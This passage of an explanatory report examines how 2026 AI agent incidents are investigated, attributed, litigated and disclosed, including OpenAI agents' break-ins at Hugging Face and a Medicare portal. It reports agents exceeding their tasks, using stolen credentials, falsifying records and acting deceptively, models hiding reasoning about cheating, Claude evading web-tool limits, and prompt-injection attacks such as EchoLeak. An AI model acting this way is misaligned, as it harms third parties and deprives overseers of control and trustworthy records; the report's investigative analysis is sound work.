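| CHIEF, the previous best for steps (2026) | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA (October 2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Results have improved since 2025, but EMFA's lead over CHIEF is small. On the hand-built set of 58 failures, it amounts to two cases. EMFA ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A leading model from late 2026 might do better, although three newer open-weight models did worse in the same test.

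An approximate location can also help an investigator. *DeFA* (2026) reports that the step-by-step method found the exact step in only 22% to 27% of the Who&When cases but came within three steps in about 60%. In a 100-step log, an estimate that close saves most of the reading, as long as a person checks it.

The cause of a failed run is partly a matter of opinion. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement was almost perfect on runs averaging 29 steps, at 0.91 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but it was 0.67 on programming runs averaging 120 steps. The answer also depends on how the cause is defined. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, the cause under the definition in *Who&When* would normally be the first agent, because it made the earliest correctable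 error. Under the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, it would be the checker, because the run could still have been saved until then, while a fault tree would include both errors.

Researchers can label the faulty step with more certainty if they cause the failure deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. But planted errors can be too easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple program that scores the words of each step without looking at any other step. It found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps in runs from the two agent systems in the collection that record reasoning.

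Models trained on such data can learn to detect side effects of planting an error instead of the error itself. In one of the two systems, the agents' written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored 41 percentage points above GPT-4.1. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9. On a different dataset, the word-scoring approach found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones. A company choosing one of these tools should therefore test it on its own real failures.

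None of these datasets closely resembles a serious incident. Most of the runs are failed attempts at research questions, puzzles or programming tasks, and the investigator knows from the start that the run failed and that a single step caused the failure.

### What an agent's written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators rely heavily on this text. When Xu and Gao removed it from the runs of one agent system, three leading models became much less accurate at finding planted errors, dropping 42 to 46 percentage points from just under 60%. The errors were unusually obvious in that system's reasoning, so the text may help less in ordinary failures.

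In the hospital case, the agent wrote in its reasoning just before the first cancellation that the list was empty and that all patients must have gone home. This proves that the empty list reached the model and that the mistaken conclusion appeared before the action. It doesn't prove that the agent cancelled the orders because of that conclusion.

Ezell and colleagues cite research from 2023 showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces its answer. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide it. The absence of a written plan to break a rule is therefore only weak evidence of an innocent mistake, though a written plan is fairly strong evidence of intent, especially if the agent then carries it out.

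An explanation the agent gives afterwards, like the "confessions" at Replit and PocketOS, is even weaker evidence, because a model can produce a fluent explanation from the log alone, as an outsider could.

Engineers can test whether an agent's written reasoning affected its actions by changing that reasoning. They might replace the hospital agent's conclusion with a sentence saying that the register may be down, and replay the next step many times. If the cancellations become much rarer, the conclusion probably contributed to them. If they continue at the same rate, the engineers should look for another cause. As before, a few replays won't settle the question.

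Investigators can't answer some questions without a record of the system's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues tried their framework on EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract private data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant through hidden commands in an email. They couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway, and the two failures would need different fixes.

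### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

Outsiders rarely get to see such records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, described an exception in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits to study how the agents had behaved before and during the July break-in. OpenAI didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000.

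The inquiry shows that investigators may get an incomplete record when the company involved selects the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out in its drafts that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196 for the third visit. In total, METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR believes the final set covered the vast majority of the relevant activity.

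Most transcripts were missing small pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the times. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record as experiments. METR found no sign of larger tampering but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to alter them.

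The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read. So METR left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analyst agents made mistakes that METR took some time to notice. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, and one didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR saw no case of its analyst agents lying, but isn't confident it would have caught one.

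OpenAI also limited what METR could publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, except where it noted this in the report. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its editing decisions.

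The inquiry describes in detail what the agents did, but it wasn't a full search for the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had said in July that such a search could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

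METR also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented replays that could have tested the agents' stated reasons. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure ways for investigators to use a model, such as supervised access on the company's premises, before an incident occurs.

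## Establishing whose system acted and who is responsible

OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out whose agents had carried out the July break-in about a week after it ended, and by late August METR had described much of what the agents did. Whether anyone broke the law is still in dispute.

Arguments about responsibility often merge three questions: which system acted, whether it malfunctioned or somebody directed it, and who is responsible for the damage. For example, Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that when AI systems act by themselves, "no clear responsible party can be identified". But OpenAI had publicly named the Hugging Face agents as its own four months earlier. Nobody has found anyone who intended the break-in, but intent matters only for some kinds of liability.

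### Why victims rarely know whose agent it was

An organisation that finds an intruder in its systems may have little more than a network address, an account name and a list of actions. The address may belong to a cloud company that rents the same machines to thousands of customers, and the account may belong to someone whose password an AI agent found. The actions can look like a skilled hacker's but happen faster.

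No general rule requires operators to label their agents' traffic. Websites can read the "user-agent string", a line of text that names the program making a request, but sending an accurate one is voluntary. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the AI company Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the shopping assistant in Perplexity's browser. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that browsers and privacy tools routinely omit identifying strings, so little can be inferred from a missing one.

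Some victims don't notice the intrusion. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the live systems of three organisations during security tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three had not detected this. Anthropic found the intrusions when it reviewed its own test records after OpenAI's announcement.

The developer therefore often has the best chance of connecting an incident to its own system. When someone reports an unexplained break-in by an AI agent, developers could search their own logs for a match, which would take them very little effort.

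### What an agent identifier would have to record

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommends in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that lawmakers require more reliable attribution of agents and specify which data developers must preserve. Both are needed because an identifier is useless unless someone keeps the record it points to.

A workable identifier would resemble a car's number plate. The organisation running an agent would give it a short-lived digital credential containing an identifying number, signed so that it is hard to forge. The agent would present the credential with each request, and the website would check the signature and store the number. After an incident, the website's operator would send the number to the organisation, which would look up the run it was issued for.

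The issuer's record would need to include the model and its version, the organisation running it, the person it was acting for, its task and permissions, and the credential's expiry time. Most of this could stay with the issuer, so that shops couldn't use identifiers to track their customers.

US Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill, the AI AGENT Act, with some of these features. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), it would create a federal registry of trusted agents, require agents to make clear to outside websites that they have valid authorisation, and have NIST identify standards for authentication. But the bill is mainly about consumers. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it covers agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform. An agent in a developer's security test has no such user, so the bill would probably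 not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Identifiers also fail when an agent logs in with someone else's account, as OpenAI's agents did on Hugging Face's platform in May. The login looks valid, and the website's records name the account holder, who may know nothing about it. Websites could tie each login to a particular device or agent, so that a copied password alone would not work.

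Open-weight models are harder to trace because anyone can run one on their own machines and leave the identifier out, and no developer has a log of what it did. A website could block all automated visitors without an identifier, but it would first have to tell them apart from people, and it would also block many harmless programs.

Identifiers will therefore mostly help to trace agents whose operators are willing to be traced. This makes them more useful for investigating malfunctions than crimes, because the operator of a malfunctioning agent didn't intend harm and has less reason to hide in advance.

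### Telling a malfunction from misuse or an attack

Once investigators know which system acted, they have to find out whether anyone directed it. They may find misuse, in which a person with ordinary access tells the system to do something harmful, or an attack, in which someone without that access takes control of the system or of what it reads.

The victim of an attack and the developer of the AI system used in it can see the event differently. Just Security cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that a China-linked group had used Claude for espionage. The targets suffered a cyberattack, but for Anthropic this was misuse, because Claude was following its users' instructions.

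The questions below go roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | What the answer means |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI system do this? | The victim's times, addresses and accounts, matched with a developer's logs | If not, look for a human intruder or a staff error |
| Had anyone tampered with the model, its standing instructions or its tools? | Saved versions compared with the approved ones, and records of who changed them | If so, an attack |
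| Did an outsider give it orders through a stolen account? | Login records, checked with the account holder | If so, an attack |
| Did anything it read contain a planted command? | Every web page, email and file that the agent read | If so, and the agent obeyed, an attack |
| Did an authorised person ask for this action on this target? | The complete requests and standing instructions | If so, misuse or a mistaken order, depending on what the person knew |
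| Does the agent do the same in replays with ordinary inputs? | Repeated runs in an isolated copy | If so, strong support for a malfunction |

Investigators identify a malfunction by ruling out other explanations, so the finding depends on the quality of the logs. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions*, for example, opens with a sentence that orders any AI reader to find the article extremely insightful. If an AI system obeyed that order when asked for a summary, an investigator who had saved only the user's request might well mistake the strangely flattering answer for a malfunction. When the agent's inputs are missing, investigators should leave the cause as "undetermined".

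Deciding what an authorised person asked for is harder still, because people give agents loose instructions. But an instruction to attack one target doesn't cover every other target. OpenAI asked its agents to exploit software flaws in a test, and nobody asked them to break into Hugging Face. Techdirt argues that the agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests were doing "literally what they were asked to do", which was to reach a goal by any means, but that reading is too broad to be useful.

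Anthropic's case is less clear. Some of its models had been told that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The models went beyond what Anthropic intended, but a human mistake explains much more of the outcome than in OpenAI's case. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that the summer's incidents came from materially different control failures, and that treating them as one problem will lead to the wrong fixes.

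By contrast, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Binance says they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The FBI has blamed North Korea, according to The Record.

There is no sign that Binance's AI tool did anything its hijackers didn't want, so the incident looks like an attack rather than a malfunction. The distinction affects the repair. According to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, Binance rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials linked to the affected engineers. That is a sensible response to intruders, and retraining the model would have done little to keep them out. Calling the incident an attack doesn't settle who is responsible, because Binance's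 customers can still ask why the tool had so much access.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was using Maven, a system supplied by the software company Palantir, to help choose targets. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

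The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. These officials said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Some retellings go further, such as *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that summarises the same findings under a headline that mentions only AI.

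The Pentagon itself hasn't published any findings. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the results in July. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the findings would stay unpublished until after the November elections. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) said they were still unpublished on 26 November, and no release was known as of early December.

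Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. Even if a human did, that doesn't show how much AI contributed, because the person may have approved an AI recommendation without checking it.

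At least three explanations fit the public reports. Maven may have passed on an old database entry that listed the site as military, in which case the error was in data that people had failed to update. It may have misclassified the building from images, which would be a malfunction. Or it may have displayed enough warning signs for a careful officer to stop, but nobody looked at them. More than one of these could have happened.

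A few records would probably settle the question. The history of the target entry would show who or what first marked the site, and the dates of the images would show whether the school was visible in them. Maven's logs would show what it recommended, with what confidence, and whether it used Claude for this target. The approval record would show what the officers saw and how long they spent on it. The US government or its contractors presumably hold all of these records. Until someone releases them, it's reasonable to call Minab an event in which AI reportedly played a part, but not an established AI malfunction.

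### When several parties share the responsibility

The data loss at PocketOS involved four companies: Anthropic, Cursor, the cloud provider Railway and PocketOS itself. It would probably not have happened if any one of them had not been involved, so causation alone is not enough to decide how they should share the cost.

Testing can add another party. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory was running. Google controlled the model's training, while the laboratory presumably controlled much of the test environment.

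Forkast describes proposed US legislation that would assign liability by practical control, so that developers couldn't easily blame users for faults in a system's design or safety settings. This is a sensible starting point because it holds liable someone who could have prevented the harm. In the PocketOS case, though, all four companies had practical control over something, so a court would still have to decide each one's share of the liability.

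On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's shopping assistant off Amazon's website. Ropes & Gray explains that the hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The court took that to mean a person and treated the assistant as only a tool. It held that the user had accessed the site, because the user's own browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did.

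The ruling is narrow. The court left open what happens when an agent has more autonomy or when the developer's servers contact the other party directly, and the case involved an agent that did what its user wanted. If an agent asked to buy toilet paper breaks into a seller's account to get a discount, the user may have "accessed" the account in the court's sense without intending to.

### Why hacking law fits an uninstructed agent badly

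The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face breach would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

Federal prosecutors must be prepared to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised at the time, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have known those facts, but OpenAI says its staff didn't know that its agents were there. Although the agents may have had the relevant facts, a tool isn't a person under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told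 Johnson that he wouldn't look to current law for a charge.

Cohen and colleagues make the opposing case. One clause of the CFAA covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to run a model that is very good at hacking with its safeguards off and an outside connection. But in that clause recklessness applies to the damage, and the access still has to be intentional. Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only over a violation, so they face the same obstacle.

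Their precedents have a similar weakness, because both involve a deliberate act and nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen to enter Hugging Face's computers. In 1991 a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who wrote a self-copying program to enter other people's computers. It spread through university and military machines and did more damage than he intended. In 2021 another court let a claim proceed against Porsche, which had chosen to send a remote software update that had unintended effects on a car.

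A better argument is that the companies now know the risk. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might break in. After several incidents, a developer that repeats a test without fixing its containment is much closer to acting knowingly, though knowing that a break-in might happen is still different from knowing that it will. UW Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) reports that Ryan Calo of the University of Washington thinks a criminal case would require a company to be at least reckless, and that he doubts such a case would succeed.

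Prosecutors also have other priorities. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should go after people who create such models to commit crimes.

葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. Operators would be liable only if they knew of the danger. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so it would cover cases that laws requiring intent miss. It would also allow criminal punishment for a mistake, which many lawyers would find too harsh.

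### The case for negligence and product liability

Negligence law avoids the problem of intent because it depends on whether a party took reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The earlier rule for pausing a system makes the same comparison, except that a court counts outsiders' losses. In the earlier example of a $5 million break-in, a developer that ignored an alert with a 5% chance of being real would impose an expected loss of $250,000 on others to save itself $50,000. Courts use the formula only loosely, but a credible threat of liability would give developers a reason to pause their systems sooner.

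A negligence claim over the Hugging Face breach would focus on what OpenAI knew and did before 11 July, especially its decision to continue the test after the 27 June alert. The claimant wouldn't have to show that anyone wanted the agents to break in.

The developer will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen the agents' route. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that courts shouldn't excuse a developer just because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. This seems right for break-ins too. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, so a break-in was a foreseeable kind of harm even if nobody could have foreseen the route. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that each further incident would make the next easier to call foreseeable.

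Jack Nelson, a security executive quoted by Tucker, compares such a developer to a tiger owner who didn't lock the cage. The comparison implies stricter liability for the companies than Nelson may have meant, because under the traditional common-law rule, a tiger's owner is liable for the harm it does even if the cage was locked.

Product liability comes closer to that stricter rule, since a seller can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. The proposed AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products for this purpose, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Product liability would suit a case in which a robotaxi drives into floodwater. It suits the Hugging Face breach less well, because the model chiefly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never sold. Courts would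 also have to decide when a language model's occasional error counts as a defect.

Neither kind of claim would be easy to bring. US courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and an organisation that lost only a few days of staff time may not think a lawsuit is worthwhile. A claimant would also need the developer's internal records to show what the developer knew. Two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered hadn't noticed, so they couldn't have sued until somebody told them.

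## Notifying the people and organisations affected

When an AI agent enters an organisation's systems, the organisation may not find out unless the developer tells it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the server behind a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, learned of the breach in September from an email OpenAI sent. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

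### What a first notice should contain

Whoever reads a first notice has to decide what to do in the next hour. Suppose a developer's agent, during a test, gets into the online booking system of a dental clinic. A useful first notice might read:

> Between 14:05 and 14:40 UTC on 3 March, an AI agent we were testing entered your booking system without permission. We have stopped the agent. It opened about 60 appointment records and created a user account called "temp-04". Please delete that account, change your administrator password and keep your server logs for that week. We have not yet checked whether the agent opened any patient notes. We will write again by 17:00 UTC tomorrow. To confirm that this message is genuine, call the security number on our website and quote case 118.

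The exact times let the clinic find the activity in its own logs. Because the developer admits the agent was its own, the clinic doesn't have to spend a week looking for a criminal. The phone number matters because an unexpected email reporting a break-in and asking for a password change looks like a scam.

A notice that reports "no evidence" of access should make clear whether investigators checked every action or haven't looked yet, because the phrase can mean either. In its September email, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had "found no evidence" that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes a later OpenAI statement that lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, or it may have meant different credentials, but the first statement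 could have led Services Australia to put off changing its passwords.

A malfunction in a deployed product often affects several groups, who need different information. In the earlier hospital example, where an agent cancelled 340 valid drug orders, the nurses need to know within minutes, because they can still give the missed doses. Patients need to know what they missed and whether it matters. Other hospitals that use the same agent need a warning before their patient registers next go down for maintenance, and only the supplier may know which hospitals those are.

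CISA and the FBI have published guidance for service providers on communicating after major outages. ClearanceJobs reports that the guidance recommends a factual summary, free of PR spin and tailored to audiences chosen in advance. The guidance isn't about AI, but the operator of an AI system could also prepare lists in advance of the nurses, patients and other customers to notify.

### Choosing the channel

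The developer should phone someone at the affected organisation who can act, and send the same facts in writing to its security contact. Email alone is risky. The false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police went to a spam folder, and an emailed warning about it could have too.

A practitioner quoted by Security Magazine values the CISA and FBI guidance mainly for its practical detail, such as its advice that organisations assume their usual channels may fail in a crisis and test backup channels beforehand. Backup channels are also useful when an AI agent has obtained a victim's passwords, because the agent, or anyone else who has found the same passwords, may be able to read a notice sent by email.

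### Whether to wait for the full facts

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts. There is a reasonable case for waiting. OpenAI was searching the records of billions of runs, and by October it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Hasty notices could have sent their security teams looking for intrusions that hadn't happened. For example, OpenAI's agents retrieved statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but the material appears to have been public already, and OpenAI found that the agents hadn't compromised any system there. A few false alarms would also make people slower to act on the next notice. A developer's lawyers may want to wait too because, as Hoefer points out, a candid incident report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when.

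The argument for early notice is that a recipient with only partial information can still close the security hole, change passwords and save its logs before they expire. Suppose Services Australia kept its server logs for 60 days. Logs from 19 June would have lasted until 18 August. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so an immediate notice would have left six days to save them. The actual notice would have arrived 23 days too late. While OpenAI investigated, the hole also stayed open, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

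The recipient may also have evidence that the developer lacks. OpenAI and Hugging Face understood the July break-in only after they compared their findings.

Waiting doesn't guarantee an accurate notice. OpenAI took about a month to email Services Australia and still seems to have got the credentials wrong, or at least described them misleadingly. Kwon now thinks it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

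When an AI system breaks into an organisation, it seems right for the developer to notify that organisation early and investigate the cause afterwards. Before the first notice, the developer needs to establish only that its system acted and that it got into that particular organisation. If an agent only collected public pages, a later notice does little harm and spares the recipient an unnecessary emergency.

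### The Medicare statistics portal

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was running on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had given it a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent had trouble finding the answer, tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare, and then turned to the portal.

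The fullest account of what followed is in almost 100 pages of government emails and texts, which a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the chronology in Australian Eastern time. The break-in happened around 4 or 5am on 19 June, which was still 18 June in the US, so both dates appear in news reports.

| Step | Dates | Delay | Who caused it |
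|---|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days | OpenAI |
| From that record to the email | 12 August to 10 September, 2.42am | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the email to the first reading | 10 September to 11 September, 2.12pm | 35.5 hours | OpenAI, which chose a public inbox, and Services Australia, which checked it once a day |
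| From the reading to confirmation of the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days, including a weekend | Services Australia |
| From confirmation to the prime minister's office | 15 to about 19 September | About 4 days | Australian agencies |
| From there to publication | About 19 to 24 September | About 5 days | The Australian government |

The process took 97 days. OpenAI was responsible for the first 83, and the other 14 passed after its email reached the government. Services Australia reportedly passed the case to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and signals intelligence agency, on 15 September. But the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the case until nine days after the email.

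Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government, through a public-facing mailbox, was also unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). The choice of inbox deserved criticism, but by itself it added at most a day and a half to the delay. Services Australia had set up that address to receive cybersecurity tips from the public, so it wasn't an absurd place to send one.

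The wording of OpenAI's email may have caused more delay than the inbox it was sent to. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and said that a model had "identified a way" to run commands on the server. It also mentioned that the model had read internal files and created a small test file. A busy analyst could easily take this for a researcher's bug report, and Services Australia's staff first checked whether the vulnerability was real. If OpenAI had opened by stating that its agent had broken into the server in June, the staff would probably have told senior officials sooner.

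Even after confirming the flaw, the government wasn't confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, 12 days after offering one in its email. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) gives the briefing's date but doesn't explain the wait.

Some of the last five days may have been useful, because the government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems, and publishing a flaw before fixing it helps others exploit it. In the tabled messages, staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A developer and an affected party can avoid this by agreeing in their first call on a publication date and a fallback in case the news leaks.

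### OpenAI's apology and the remaining disagreements

When Albanese first made the breach public, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had taken actions it did not intend, and said it had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information. A few days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the unauthorised access and acknowledged that the company should have handled its response better. Kwon told the inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI should have informed those affected "much sooner" and through channels that reached more parts of the government. So the two sides now largely agree about the delay and the inbox. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese has called the company constructive and open since the breach became public.

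OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about what kind of event the incident was. OpenAI describes it as a new kind of cyber incident and an "emerging global challenge". Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called it a warning about technology that companies develop "without safeguards and without guardrails". The government is considering whether anyone committed a crime. OpenAI concedes that the model lacked the full safeguards of its public products.

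Albanese assumed the agent was researching medicine spending for commercial reasons, whereas OpenAI says the question was one of many it uses to train models to find public information. OpenAI could have prevented some of this suspicion by stating the agent's task in its first notice.

Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. Marles had partly conceded this when he said the data was "not sitting behind a particularly high fence". But better website security wouldn't have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling Services Australia about the breach. Kwon and Marles agree that nobody's medical records were accessed.

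### Anthropic's actions on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four groups of unintended actions by its models during tests and internal use. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier.

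The Philadelphia murder tip and the 20 incomplete visa applications both involved real forms. Anthropic told the police within a week or two of finding the tip, while OpenAI took at least twice as long to tell Services Australia.

The visa case is harder to judge because Anthropic hasn't said publicly when it discovered the applications. The model submitted them in May and August, so more than four months passed between the first one and publication. If Anthropic had noticed the May applications at the time, it could probably have prevented those in August. An incomplete application that nobody processes does little damage, but the repetition of the same mistake three months later suggests that nobody was checking what the model submitted.

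Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, but it didn't name the organisations in its report. It said they had asked not to be named and that details could expose weaknesses in their systems. Separating notification from publication is sensible here, because the affected party needs every detail and the public needs far fewer. But it also means outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's claim that the impact was minimal. They could check it in the Philadelphia case because the police spoke publicly about the tip.

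### Gemini and the three companies

In May 2026 Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Irregular had asked the model to retrieve information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. The model wasn't supposed to have internet access. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), it took no information.

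Irregular says it informed the AI developers involved in late July. Google publicly confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, nearly two months later, after an enquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. Google explained that it didn't regard the episode as "misalignment", meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) reports the company's view that this was "mistaken identity" and that the model acted appropriately.

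Although Google has a point about the model, since stopping is much better than carrying on, its explanation is a poor reason not to notify those affected. A company that finds a stranger has got into its systems needs to change its passwords whether the stranger was malicious or confused. Developers should decide whom to notify based on what happened to the people or organisations affected, and debate the model's behaviour later.

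Google says its security team contacted the three affected companies, but no public account gives the date. If it did so in late July, the public silence until September did those companies little harm and mattered more to others who run similar tests and might have checked their own set-ups sooner. If it did so only in September, the companies spent nearly two extra months without knowing that their passwords were easy to guess or find.

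An outside tester can add a step to notification. In this case, Irregular ran the exercise and told Google, which then told the companies. A testing contract should specify whether the tester or its client notifies victims, because otherwise each may reasonably expect the other to do it.

### Why detection and notification need different remedies

All four cases in the table arose in training, testing or internal use, so they may not be typical of deployed products. Developers keep unusually full records of their own tests, which should make failures easier to detect there.

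| Case | Start | Detection by the developer | Notification of the affected party | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| False tip in Philadelphia (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | No public date | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Intrusions at three companies (Google) | May | Late July, from Irregular | No public date | 18 September |

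Detection took longer than notification in both the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the only two with enough dates to compare these delays. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach about 54 days after the break-in and notified Services Australia about 29 days after that. In Philadelphia, notification accounted for a week or two of the 81-day total.

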